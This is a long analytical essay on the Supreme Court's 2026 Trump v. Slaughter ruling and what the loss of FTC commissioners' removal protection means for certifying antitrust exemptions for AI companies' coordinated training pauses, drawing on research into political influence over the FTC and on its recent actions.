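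On September 22, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended AliKhan's ruling and took the case before the appeals court had decided it (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). The justices split 6–3 and did not explain their decision, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (Dwyer, 2025). They heard argument in December. Slaughter was still out of office on June 29, 2026, when the Court ruled against her, again 6–3.

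### The majority's argument and the dissent

Roberts begins with the text of Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one President and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The framers considered an executive council and rejected it, partly because the public can't tell whom to blame when several people share power. But one President needs subordinates to run a government, and Roberts infers that he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them.

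Sotomayor replies that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and neither she nor Roberts can point to a clause that settles whether the President may remove officials at will. She adds that having a single President doesn't imply that his power to fire people is unlimited. Alexander Hamilton argued for a single executive in the *Federalist* essays, yet he also wrote there that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answers that Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 he had plainly accepted the President's removal power.

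The majority therefore relies heavily on events in 1789, when the First Congress created the Department of Foreign Affairs and debated who could remove its head. James Madison argued that the Constitution gave the President that power, and his side won a law that assumed he had it. Roberts concludes that Congress recognized a power it could not limit. According to Sotomayor, the members were debating whether the Senate had to agree to a removal, and no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could restrict the President's reasons for one. She cites Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to the majority's view, who also concluded that the vote did not settle whether Congress could impose such restrictions. Roberts calls the two questions "one and the same" because Congress cannot alter a power that comes from the Constitution. Sotomayor has the better argument here, because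 Roberts's reasoning works only if the constitutional power was unlimited in the first place, which is what they disagree about.

A long record of practice also supports her. Congress gave removal protection to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and to dozens of agencies after it, and more than a dozen presidents accepted it. Roberts is not persuaded, noting that in 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions, even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions.

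Roberts's argument about the FTC itself is stronger. Under about 80 statutes, the agency writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The Court had already held that each of these activities is executive. Humphrey's Executor, by its own terms, protected only officials who exercised no executive power, and neither Slaughter nor Sotomayor claimed that the modern FTC exercises none.

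Sotomayor answers that the commission of 1935 could also investigate, make rules and bring cases, and the Court still upheld its commissioners' protection from removal. If Congress has given the commission too much power since then, she argues, the Court could take away the excess and leave that protection in place. The Court did something similar in 2021 when it limited the powers of certain patent judges. Under the majority's approach, the FTC instead keeps its power to demand documents, make rules and sue, and the President can now fire its commissioners at will.

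On precedent, Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." He found the old reasoning confused, inconsistent with later cases and hard for judges to apply. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on it for 90 years when it designed agencies. Roberts replied that this was the problem, because an agency insulated from the President tends to fall under the influence of Congress instead, and he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, in support. A certifier protected from removal would still have faced pressure from the legislators who controlled its budget, but members of Congress can't dismiss a commissioner in the middle of a case, as the President now can.

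### Gorsuch on the powers that remain

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the power it had given the President. Congress let the independent agencies make law and judge disputes as well as enforce statutes, and he suspects that it might not have done so had it known that a President would control them. He wrote that the agencies can still judge cases in-house, but now under the President's control.

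He worries most about agencies acting in combination. A business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not if a second also issued a hostile rule and a third brought charges. AI companies that asked for clearance of a pause would be exposed in this way because they also depend on the Commerce Department's export controls, government contracts and the outcome of the FTC's consumer-protection inquiry. A company that wanted to keep its clearance would have a reason to make concessions on any of these.

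Gorsuch adds that such powers are hard to take back. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep it can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of each house. If Congress passed an exemption law with no expiry date, it could therefore be unable to withdraw the FTC's power to license slowdowns, even in the next session.

Gorsuch's remedy is for the courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, which limits the power Congress may delegate. They have rarely done so since they struck down the New Deal's industrial codes. If more justices agreed with him, a statute that let the FTC exempt agreements "in the public interest" would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. A statute that listed the dangers, the permitted restrictions and the maximum length of a pause would be much safer. He also supports the major questions doctrine,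 which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for any extraordinary power. Under that doctrine, the FTC would struggle to find authority in its existing statutes to certify AI agreements.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she fights her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the vote was 5–4, with Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joining the three justices who dissented in Slaughter's case. The majority held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also upheld the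 law that lets a President remove governors only for cause, although the government had not challenged it.

Roberts based this exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The President had little or no say over most of their directors. Roberts drew from them the principle that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", and held that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

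The historical support for the Federal Reserve exception is weak. As Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent, the early banks were largely private companies, so their independence did not restrict the President's power to dismiss government officials. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* adds that Hamilton wanted the Treasury Secretary to inspect the bank. The Secretary served at the President's pleasure and is arguably the closer ancestor of today's Board of Governors. Sunstein, in *The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact*, notes that the old banks had nothing like the modern Federal Reserve's functions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Kavanaugh was more open about the practical concern, warning of turmoil in the world economy if the Federal Reserve's status came into doubt.

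The stated reason for the exception is historical, and the Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for founding-era models in future cases. Officials of the agency that supervises credit unions already claim the "same lineage" as the Federal Reserve, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. If fear of the consequences is the real reason, however, supporters of an independent AI certifier might ask for an exception too, since an AI catastrophe could be worse than a banking panic.

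An AI certifier would struggle to find such a model. The closest may be the board that granted patents under the Patent Act of 1790. It decided whether an invention was useful and important enough to deserve a legal privilege at the expense of the inventor's rivals, much like deciding whether a safety agreement deserves an exemption. Its members were the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General, and the President could dismiss all three.

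Just Security also raises the possibility that a later Court will broaden the exception to cover the FTC again. That could happen with different justices, but companies that want to sign an agreement now can't rely on it.

### Whether certifying is executive power

The President may dismiss FTC commissioners whatever other duties Congress gives them, because they make rules and bring lawsuits. The question therefore matters only if Congress wants to create a separate certifier with removal protection.

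Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties", with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". A lawyer for an independent certifier would first argue that it doesn't act "against" the companies that apply to it. If it grants three AI companies permission to pause training for 90 days, it lifts a prohibition for them. It doesn't fine them or order them to do anything, and a refusal leaves them where they were before they applied. The certifier could also lack the power to sue or make rules, two of the three powers that made the FTC's case easy for the majority. Roberts also accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and he cited an earlier contrast between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

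A lawyer for the President would point out that a clearance takes away the ability of customers, competitors and state attorneys general to sue over the pause. The clearance is valuable to the companies because it blocks those suits. An FTC advisory opinion would have a better claim to be merely informative, because it leaves other people's rights alone.

Under the earlier cases, a decision can also be executive when it helps the person who applied for it. The 1983 ruling on the legislative veto began when the Attorney General suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation under a statute that allowed relief in cases of hardship. The decision helped Chadha, and the Court still treated it as executive. That suspension is probably the closest parallel to an antitrust clearance in the cases Roberts relied on. He also quoted a 1986 ruling that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is "the very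 essence" of execution, and a certifier would interpret the law for this purpose with every application.

The effect on the Justice Department is a further reason to call certification executive. Roberts treated the choice of which lawsuits to bring as a power that Congress may not separate from the executive branch. A binding clearance would let an official whom the President could not dismiss decide which agreements the President's prosecutors may not challenge. The certifier's lawyer could answer that Congress may exempt whatever it likes, and that prosecutors have no discretion to enforce a prohibition that no longer applies. That answer is good when Congress itself writes the exemption into law, but weaker when the exemption depends on someone else's judgment that a particular pause does more good than harm. On the whole, the present majority would very likely call certification executive.

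### A body with no other job

Congress might try to avoid this result by giving the body less to decide. For example, the law itself could exempt any pause of up to 90 days once an expert board found that a model had crossed a stated danger threshold. The board would only report a fact, not make policy.

The 1986 ruling, Bowsher v. Synar, is a serious obstacle. A federal deficit law required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court held that the Comptroller General was executing the law, because he had to interpret it and his conclusions determined the cuts. Making a finding that automatically switched off antitrust law would look much like executing the law too. The board could keep removal protection if it reported only to Congress, since Roberts allows independent agencies that help Congress with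 its own work. Congress would then have to pass the exemption, however, and might not do so in time to address the danger.

A tribunal has better prospects, because the majority left open whether judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, may have tenure protection. Roberts also described the war claims commission in the 1958 case as "solely adjudicatory", without saying whether that precedent survives. Congress could set up a certifying tribunal to hear the companies on one side and the Justice Department or customers on the other, and decide on the evidence they present. It would have no staff to investigate companies and no program of its own.

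Sotomayor doubts that the majority can explain such an exception, because the Court regards decisions by executive agencies as executive even when they resemble a judge's. A certifier's work would also be closer to policymaking than the Tax Court's, which is to decide what a taxpayer owes under existing law, mostly on past events. The certifier would have to predict whether a pause will make the public safer and judge whether the gain is worth the loss of competition.

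Congress might also be able to protect lower-ranking FTC officials from dismissal, such as a technical examiner who judges whether a model is dangerous. The Court did not overrule its precedents on "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the President, and the Congressional Research Service lists their status among the open questions. But the commissioners would need to be able to review the examiner's decisions, and the President could dismiss the commissioners.

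Companies that relied on a certifier protected from removal would take a legal risk, though perhaps a tolerable one. If a court later struck down the protection, the clearances already granted would not automatically become void. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), the Court held that an unlawful limit on removal does not by itself void what the official has done. Courts usually strike out the protection and leave the agency in place. The independent body that had cleared the companies could therefore come under the President's control in the middle of a pause.

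### What survives on paper

The statute still contains the rest of the FTC's design, including its five seats, staggered terms and partisan-balance rule. If Congress gives clearance decisions to the commission, the President cannot sign a clearance himself. He needs a majority of the participating commissioners to vote for it.

It is less clear whether the President may tell commissioners how to vote. The Court decided only that he may dismiss them, but Roberts also wrote that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", which suggests that he may give instructions as well. Procedural rules can still limit how he gives them. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the President and his staff may not privately lobby the committee that grants exemptions from the Endangered Species Act, because it decides on a formal record. The President could already dismiss nearly all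 its members, so Trump v. Slaughter does not obviously undermine that ruling. A similar rule for AI clearances could keep a President from privately lobbying a commissioner about a pending case, but he could still dismiss a commissioner for an earlier vote.

A commissioner's seven-year term is now only a maximum. Because terms are staggered, a new President used to inherit commissioners he had not chosen and had to wait for their seats to open. Now he can replace all five as fast as the Senate confirms successors. If companies had a clearance for a year-long pause, the President could remove every commissioner who had voted for it soon after his inauguration.

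The Court also did not decide whether the partisan-balance rule is constitutional. A President who wanted to challenge it could quote Roberts's closing remark that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Defenders of the rule could reply that Congress has long set qualifications for the offices it creates, and that limiting whom the President appoints is different from limiting whom he may dismiss.

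The President has little need to challenge the rule, because it limits each party to three seats but doesn't guarantee either party any. He can dismiss the minority party's commissioners for any reason or none, and then not nominate replacements. The Senate can reject his nominees but can't appoint its own, and the statute sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. He could keep three members of his own party and leave the other two seats vacant for his whole term without breaking the rule. When the Court decided Slaughter's case, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

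## Whether the commission was insulated from politics before 2025

How much independence the FTC lost with its removal protection depends on how well that protection had shielded it from politics. Members of Congress can press the commission to favor their constituents or to bring more cases of a certain kind. A President can change its general policy, for instance by making it tougher on mergers, or dictate the result of a single case. Removal protection did not restrain Congress, and it only slowed a President who wanted a new general policy. It mainly kept Presidents from dictating results in single cases, because a commissioner who refused an order could keep the job.

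The best-documented American example of political dictation probably comes from the Justice Department. In a telephone call he taped in April 1971, President Richard Nixon ordered Deputy Attorney General Richard Kleindienst to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon threatened to remove the head of the Antitrust Division within the hour. The department got more time from the Supreme Court and settled the case that summer.

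Research on the FTC has nothing like that tape. The nearest counterpart is that Joseph Simons reportedly refused to pursue political speech. He stayed on as chairman afterward. Most studies measure committee seats, donations, votes or numbers of cases, from which researchers have to infer what happened in private.

### What a President could do without dismissing anyone

*Debunking Humphrey's Executor* (Crane, 2016) lists four features that the Supreme Court thought justified the FTC's independence in 1935, one of which was that the commission would be nonpartisan and apolitical. Congress had not insulated it from politicians to that extent. Kovacic and Winerman (2023) describe the agency's relationship to the political process as a vital consideration in its design. The founding act let the President or either house of Congress direct the commission to investigate an alleged antitrust violation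 and report the facts, though the President could not tell the commissioners how to vote at the end of an investigation.

Until 1950 the commissioners chose their own chairman. A reorganization that year gave the choice to the President and put the chairman in charge of the staff, so the chairman largely decides which investigations get staff and which proposals come to a vote. The President can replace the chairman at any time without giving a reason. Before 2025 the statute protected only the chairman's seat as a commissioner, so a President who wanted a favor in one case could already threaten the chairman with demotion.

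Vacancies gave the President further influence, because commissioners often leave before their seven years are up. In April 2018 the Senate confirmed five new commissioners on the same day, so Trump filled the whole commission in his first term without dismissing anyone. Two of the five, Slaughter and Chopra, were Democrats. President Biden got a working majority in less than six months, when the Senate confirmed Lina Khan in June 2021, and he made her chair at once. In July, as Edwards recounts, the commission voted 3–2 along party lines to rescind a 1995 policy that had spared most merging companies from needing the FTC's approval for later deals. Chopra left for another agency in October, and the commission was split 2–2 until the following May. The old rules could thus delay a President's program by some months, but they didn't stop it.

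*Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* examines how new leaders condemned the agency's existing policies and set out to reverse them after the elections of 1968, 1980 and 2020. Its premise is that a President is entitled to appoint people who will change the agency's direction. After 1980 the previous chairman, Michael Pertschuk, stayed on as a commissioner and fought his successor, James Miller, on a range of issues. When Pertschuk left in 1984, he gave a House committee a 370-page report on the damage he thought Miller had done, and Miller responded with a 189-page report of his own (Marx and Weingarten 2025, *'When I was there'*). Protection from removal had kept a well-informed critic inside the agency but had not preserved his policies.

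*A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate, 2002) examined mergers that the FTC evaluated between 1983 and 2000. The results fit a model in which the President sets the agenda within the range of policies that Congress will accept. A new administration could change merger policy but did not always do so, because the effect depended on Congress's previous and current preferences. This is evidence that Presidents influenced general policy, but it does not show whether any President chose the result for a particular merger.

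In October 2024, days before the election, *The Federal Trade Commission Under Chair Lina Khan*, a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, accused the Biden White House of "undue" influence over the agency. The report's timing and language were partisan. But all the commissioners had removal protection then, so if the accusation is even partly true, it illustrates that such protection has no effect on a commissioner who would rather agree with the President.

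### Congress and the choice of cases

By the late 1970s the FTC had a reputation as a runaway agency. It had taken on oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and opticians, and it wanted to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The Senate held hostile hearings in 1979, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, tested whether the agency had acted on its own and concluded that it had done what its Senate overseers wanted until those overseers changed.

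*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a shorter account of Weingast and Moran's research, explains the method. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, rates every senator, and its ratings alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran compared the ratings of the Senate's consumer subcommittee with the mix of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose their terms, and a smaller share under an older law that protects small shops from price discrimination.

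After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 in two years, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The new members attacked projects their predecessors had encouraged. Weingast and Moran argue that hearings were rare before 1979 because the commission already knew what the subcommittee wanted, and that Congress could enforce its wishes through budgets and appointments.

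Thirteen years is a short period to support this conclusion, and the consumer movement of those years could have influenced the senators and the commissioners separately. Congress did not pass the Truth in Lending Act until 1968, so some of the increase in lending cases would have happened whoever sat on the subcommittee. Timothy Muris, a former FTC official and later its chairman, disputed the extent of congressional control in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran defended their finding in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). Even if they are right, they have explained the mix of cases, and a rise in lending cases is not evidence that a senator got a particular lender off.

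In *Antitrust Pork Barrel*, Faith, Leavens and Tollison (1982) examined whether the FTC was more likely to dismiss cases against firms in the districts of the members of Congress who oversaw it. They argued that political influence did affect what the commission did. Both this study and Weingast and Moran's are limited because researchers can see only the matters that the FTC chose to take up. If the FTC tended to open more weak cases in some districts, it would later dismiss more cases there even if it wasn't favoring anyone.

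Coate, Higgins and McChesney (1990) found in *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* that pressure from Congress, as well as the facts of a merger, affected the decision to oppose it. Such pressure can make challenges more likely in general without any member of Congress naming a company, so this too is mainly evidence of political influence on general policy. In an FTC working paper, Coate and Andrew Kleit found that both the legal merits and institutional factors affected the commission's rulings after full trials before its in-house judges. The institutional factors need not involve politicians, since the commission both brings such a case and hears the appeal.

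Much of this work belongs to public choice, a school of economics that assumes officials pursue their own interests as people do in markets. In *Public Choice and Antitrust*, Tollison (1985) concluded from the literature that antitrust is "at least partly a veil over a wealth-transfer process". He ran the FTC's Bureau of Economics from 1981 to 1983, so he knew the agency well, but he was also arguing for a theory. Congress is also easier to study than the White House because it publishes its committee lists and votes.

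### Mergers in the districts of powerful members

Merger review largely avoids the problem of unseen cases because the government reviews every large merger. In *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) found that companies received relatively favorable reviews if they were based in the states or districts of powerful members of the committees overseeing antitrust. In a 2017 version of the paper, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, they analyzed 1,013 mergers between American public companies from 1998 to 2010.

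The study gave each company a score by adding up the years that its own senators and representative had served on the two Judiciary Committees. In 2007, for example, the New York retailer Foot Locker scored 17 because Senator Charles Schumer had served nine years and Representative Jerrold Nadler eight. The study ranked the results of the reviews from best to worst for the companies. The government ended its review early in 479 cases, cleared another 480 later without conditions, imposed conditions in 48, and tried to block 6.

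The score made a difference only for mergers that seemed likely to reduce competition. Among these, when the buyer's score was one standard deviation higher, early clearance was 12.1 percent more likely and the review was about 5.8 days shorter, compared with an average review of 139 days. A similar increase in the target's score lengthened the review by about 13 days in a hostile takeover and shortened it by about as much in a friendly one. Members of Congress worried about local jobs would have had reason to oppose both kinds of merger, so the pattern suggests that members were helping the target company.

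Mehta and colleagues also studied 25 cases in which a member left a Judiciary Committee for reasons unrelated to mergers, mostly to join another committee. After a senior member left, merger results worsened for companies in that member's state or district compared with those for similar mergers elsewhere. They found no effect when the member was junior. This is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, and the best evidence in this literature that congressional influence reaches individual companies.

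The study by Mehta and colleagues has less bearing on the FTC's independence than it first appears to. The government cleared about 95 percent of the mergers without conditions, so the outcomes varied mostly in how long clearance took. Mehta and colleagues also could not tell which agency had reviewed each merger, because the agencies don't have to disclose it. Their results therefore combine the FTC, whose leaders had removal protection, with the Justice Department, whose leaders did not.

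One of their checks offers weak evidence that the effect comes mainly from the Justice Department. They repeated the analysis with other powerful committees, which they assumed had no authority over antitrust, and found no effect. But those committees included the commerce committees of both houses, which oversee the FTC, and the appropriations committees, which set its budget. If members influenced reviews mainly through the FTC, this check might have shown some effect, though it could have been hidden by including the other committees.

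The leading companies would have some of these connections whichever agency certified AI agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, and Senator Adam Schiff of California, who cosponsored the Senate's exemption bill, sits on the Judiciary Committee. He joined the committee too recently for the companies to score high on this measure, and there is no evidence that he has pressed either agency on their behalf.

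### The FTC and the Justice Department under different Presidents

If removal protection had made the FTC's general policy much steadier, its record should have changed less than the Justice Department's when the presidency changed hands. The figures below combine the two agencies, so they can't show whether it did, but they don't suggest large changes at either. WilmerHale's *Antitrust and M&A* (2025) reports that 37 of 1,805 merger filings in fiscal year 2023 led to an in-depth investigation. That is about 2 percent, in line with the long-term rate. According to Covington's *Biden Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution* (2025), the rate of merger enforcement under Biden was the lowest in decades, although his appointees had promised to be tougher.

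A count of cases can miss a change in policy, because companies that expect a challenge may drop a merger or never propose it. The two agencies are also hard to compare because, as Analysis Group's *Mergers and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2023) notes, they largely cover different industries. If the FTC became stricter than the Justice Department under some President, the reason could be a wave of mergers in the FTC's industries.

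### Whether the minority commissioners were real opponents

Reserving seats for the other party does little to check the President if he can fill them with his friends. In 1976 a Senate committee's report on appointments to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission since 1949 concluded that Presidents of both parties had avoided appointing genuine members of the opposition. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) tested whether that was still true, using appointments from 1979 to 2014 at 23 agencies with partisan-balance rules, including the FTC. They could estimate the politics of 578 of the 722 appointees from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative.

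| President | Average for own-party appointees | Average for other-party appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80) | −0.494 | 0.301 | 0.795 |
| Reagan | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.802 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.846 | −0.162 | 1.008 |
| Clinton | −0.875 | 0.747 | 1.622 |
| George W. Bush | 0.873 | −0.830 | 1.703 |
| Obama (2009–14) | −1.015 | 0.902 | 1.917 |

The political gap between the two parties' appointees more than doubled. The Democrats Reagan appointed were centrists on average, but from 2000 on, appointees from each party had almost the same politics whichever party's President chose them. Feinstein and Hemel found that the gap was no wider when the President's opponents controlled the Senate, which suggests that the Senate wasn't forcing Presidents to choose real opponents. They think it more likely that the parties had changed, so that a Democratic President could no longer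 find many qualified Republicans who agreed with him.

These averages cover all 23 agencies, and the FTC could differ from them. Donations can also be strategic, especially when the donor hopes for an appointment, though Feinstein and Hemel cite research that most donors give to candidates they agree with. Above all, they measured who got the seats, not how the commissioners voted. The study therefore supports only the first step of the argument for minority seats. The FTC's minority commissioners were probably real opponents of the President, so the public could have learned something from their agreement with a clearance.

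Under the partisan-balance rule, a new President inherits at most three commissioners from the other party, and often only one of them has to leave before the President's party can take the majority. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that an effective partisan-balance rule is less of a threat to a sitting President than it appears.

### How often the commissioners disagreed

Mary Azcuenaga, a political independent who served on the FTC from 1984 to 1998, told Marx and Weingarten that about 98 percent of its decisions in her time were unanimous. Her figure is from memory and presumably includes many routine decisions. But chairmen also worked for agreement. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the commission under President Clinton, thought it would do better in court and in Congress if it voted 5–0. His competition director visited the Republican commissioners so often that he joked about wearing out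 his shoes.

Commissioners agreed less often on mergers from 2017 to 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Merger Enforcement Shows Bipartisan Trends Under Different Presidential Administrations* (2025), the commission was unanimous in about 74 percent of the mergers it fought in court and 84 percent of those it settled. The law firm found 11 votes that split by party, nine of them on settlements. In more than half of the 11, all the commissioners wanted to act, but the Democrats dissented because they found the settlement too weak. Only four were about whether to bring a case, and Republicans dissented in all four. These included the challenges to Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision and Meta's purchase of the fitness app maker Within.

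Disagreement among commissioners had sharpened before any of them was dismissed. When the commission settled with the office supplier Staples in 2019 by a 3–2 party-line vote, Jones Day's *FTC Merger Settlement Exposes Rift Over Antitrust Merger Enforcement* (2019) described a fracture in a long-standing consensus. In September 2022 two commissioners dissented from the FTC's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the first dissent in at least 24 such hearings, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Testimony to Senate with a Dissent*. Christine Wilson resigned the next year, accusing Khan of abusing her power. In 2024 Melissa Holyoak, dissenting from a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, accused Khan of blatant electioneering (Kelley Drye's *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter*).

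Minority commissioners may have had less influence by then than they appeared to. Chris Mufarrige, who became head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2025, said that a majority often votes as a bloc, which makes it hard for the minority to change the outcome. Commissioners often voted unanimously when the law was settled and the remedy was familiar. They split over novel theories and general policy, so an application from three AI companies to stop training models would probably have divided them more than an ordinary merger did.

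Voting records are poor evidence of whether a President interfered in a particular case. If a chairman quietly dropped an investigation after a call from the White House, the commissioners might never vote on it, and Morgan Lewis counted only the cases in which the commission took action. A unanimous vote doesn't rule out interference either, because a President might demand a case that all five commissioners could support on the merits.

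### Records that could reveal dictation

To look for evidence that the White House dictated the commission's decisions, a researcher would need the staff's recommendation in every matter, including investigations that the commission closed without a vote, and records of calls and meetings between the White House and the commissioners. The researcher could then check whether the commissioners rejected the staff's advice more often when a company had recently pleased or angered the President, and whether they did so soon after hearing from the White House. Rejecting the advice would not be suspicious in itself, since commissioners are supposed to use their own judgment.

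The same records from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division would provide a comparison. If removal protection worked, suspicious reversals should have been rarer at the FTC than at the division before March 2025, and the gap should have narrowed afterwards. Measuring the change in the gap would control for lasting differences between the agencies, such as the industries they cover, but not for other things that changed in 2025, such as the people in charge. Researchers would also need a better measure of success than the early clearances that Mehta and colleagues used, because the agencies suspended those from February 2021 until early 2025.

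Most of these records are confidential. The public generally cannot request a President's papers until five years after he leaves office, and the FTC does not publish its staff's recommendations. Even complete files might be inconclusive, because a President could dictate the commission's decisions only rarely and the effect could still matter a great deal. If he dictated one decision about AI and left a thousand mergers alone, the averages would hardly change. A commissioner could also guess what the President wanted and act on it without any contact between them to record.

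## How the FTC has acted since its Democratic members were removed

Researchers may wait years for the files that could show whether the White House dictates the FTC's decisions. The agency's public conduct since March 2025 is weaker evidence, but it is available now, and much of it concerns political speech or AI.

### Two commissioners

In early December 2026 the commission's only members were two Republicans, chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, who joined in April 2025. Melissa Holyoak left in November 2025 to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. President Trump nominated David MacNeil, chief executive of the car-mat maker WeatherTech, for an open seat, then withdrew the nomination in November 2026. The same month he nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*). Mufarrige would be the third Republican,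 the most the partisan-balance rule allows. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the administration was rushing to get its nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

The FTC can exercise all its powers with two commissioners, and sometimes with one. Its founding act provides that vacancies do not impair the powers of the remaining commissioners. Under the agency's rules, a quorum is a majority of the commissioners who are in office and not recused, so the number needed falls as members leave. In 2024 the FTC brought a case over insulin prices against three companies that manage drug benefits. After the Democrats were removed, the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, were recused from the case, so nobody could act on it, and the agency suspended it in April 2025. Meador, who joined later, was the only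 commissioner who could vote on the case, and he approved a settlement with one of the companies, Express Scripts, in February 2026.

The rules also require a majority of the participating commissioners for any action. When two take part, both must agree, so either can block an action by objecting. The FTC has therefore been unable to act over a commissioner's dissent since Holyoak left. Commissioners can still publish separate statements, but they can no longer explain publicly why they voted against an action the FTC took, as Ferguson did in his 400 pages of dissents.

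Rebecca Slaughter wrote the best-known dissent between the dismissals and Holyoak's departure. A court order briefly returned her to work in September 2025, and within days the commission voted 3–1 to stop defending its ban on clauses that keep workers from joining a competitor. Ferguson had opposed the Biden-era rule from the start, so Slaughter's vote did not change the outcome, but her published objections put the case for the rule on the record. If Mufarrige is confirmed, dissents will become possible again, but only from Republicans whom the President can dismiss.

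### Omnicom and advertising boycotts

In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. As an unusual condition, it barred Omnicom from agreeing with other companies to keep advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. An individual advertiser can still tell Omnicom to keep its ads off any site it dislikes. Ferguson and Holyoak approved the order, and Meador was recused.

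The FTC justified the order under ordinary merger law. It argued that with fewer large agencies buying advertising space, the remaining ones could more easily coordinate, and it alleged that the industry had already coordinated against certain publishers. The theory has some legal support. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone often break the antitrust laws, whatever their motive, and in 1990 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused work to get higher fees. But the Court has also held that the Constitution protects a boycott by citizens who want political change. Critics of the order see advertisers' reluctance to pay for extremist content as closer to a political boycott, or simply as good business.

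NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC in February 2026. It alleges that the agency rewrote the final order after the conservative channel Newsmax complained, to keep Omnicom from using ratings like NewsGuard's. A court reviews the Justice Department's merger settlements, but the FTC can accept one by its own vote, so no judge had to approve the order before it took effect. The merging companies had no reason to appeal because they wanted the deal to go through.

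The order shows how a political condition could enter an AI clearance. Suppose the three companies that want a 90-day pause over biological weapons learn that the FTC will agree if they also promise that their models will not favor one side in political arguments. Each company would probably accept because it wants the clearance. Users and publishers outside the agreement would be the ones with a complaint, and they might have trouble showing a court that the condition injured them.

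### Media Matters

Media Matters is a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements from major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Advertisers left, and X sued the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for its communications with advertisers and other watchdogs and for the documents from its litigation with X. The agency said it was investigating whether groups had organized unlawful advertising boycotts.

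Media Matters sued, arguing that the demand punished it for its reporting. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the demand in August 2025. She found that the group would probably prove retaliation for protected speech, and wrote that such retaliation "should alarm all Americans". She relied partly on Ferguson's statement on Steve Bannon's show, before he became chairman, that the FTC should take investigative steps under Trump because progressives "fighting disinformation" would not give up after the election. He had then hired aides who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The FTC replied that the group had sued too early because a demand has no force until a court enforces it. In October an appeals court refused to suspend the judge's order while the FTC appealed.

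This episode does the most damage to the case for FTC certification. In a preliminary ruling, a judge who had reviewed evidence concluded that the agency had probably used an antitrust investigation to punish a critic. Researchers and journalists who criticize AI companies or the certifier would have reason to fear similar treatment. However, the judge did not find that Trump ordered the demand. Ferguson had announced his intentions while seeking the job, and he could have pursued them even with full protection from removal.

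### Cases against large companies

The commission has also acted against the wishes of large companies with access to the President. In April 2025 it took Meta to trial over the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in a case it had brought in 2020. It did so even though Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and, according to the Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump and offered the FTC about $1 billion to settle. The agency lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found that it had not proved that Meta was still a monopolist, and it appealed in January 2026.

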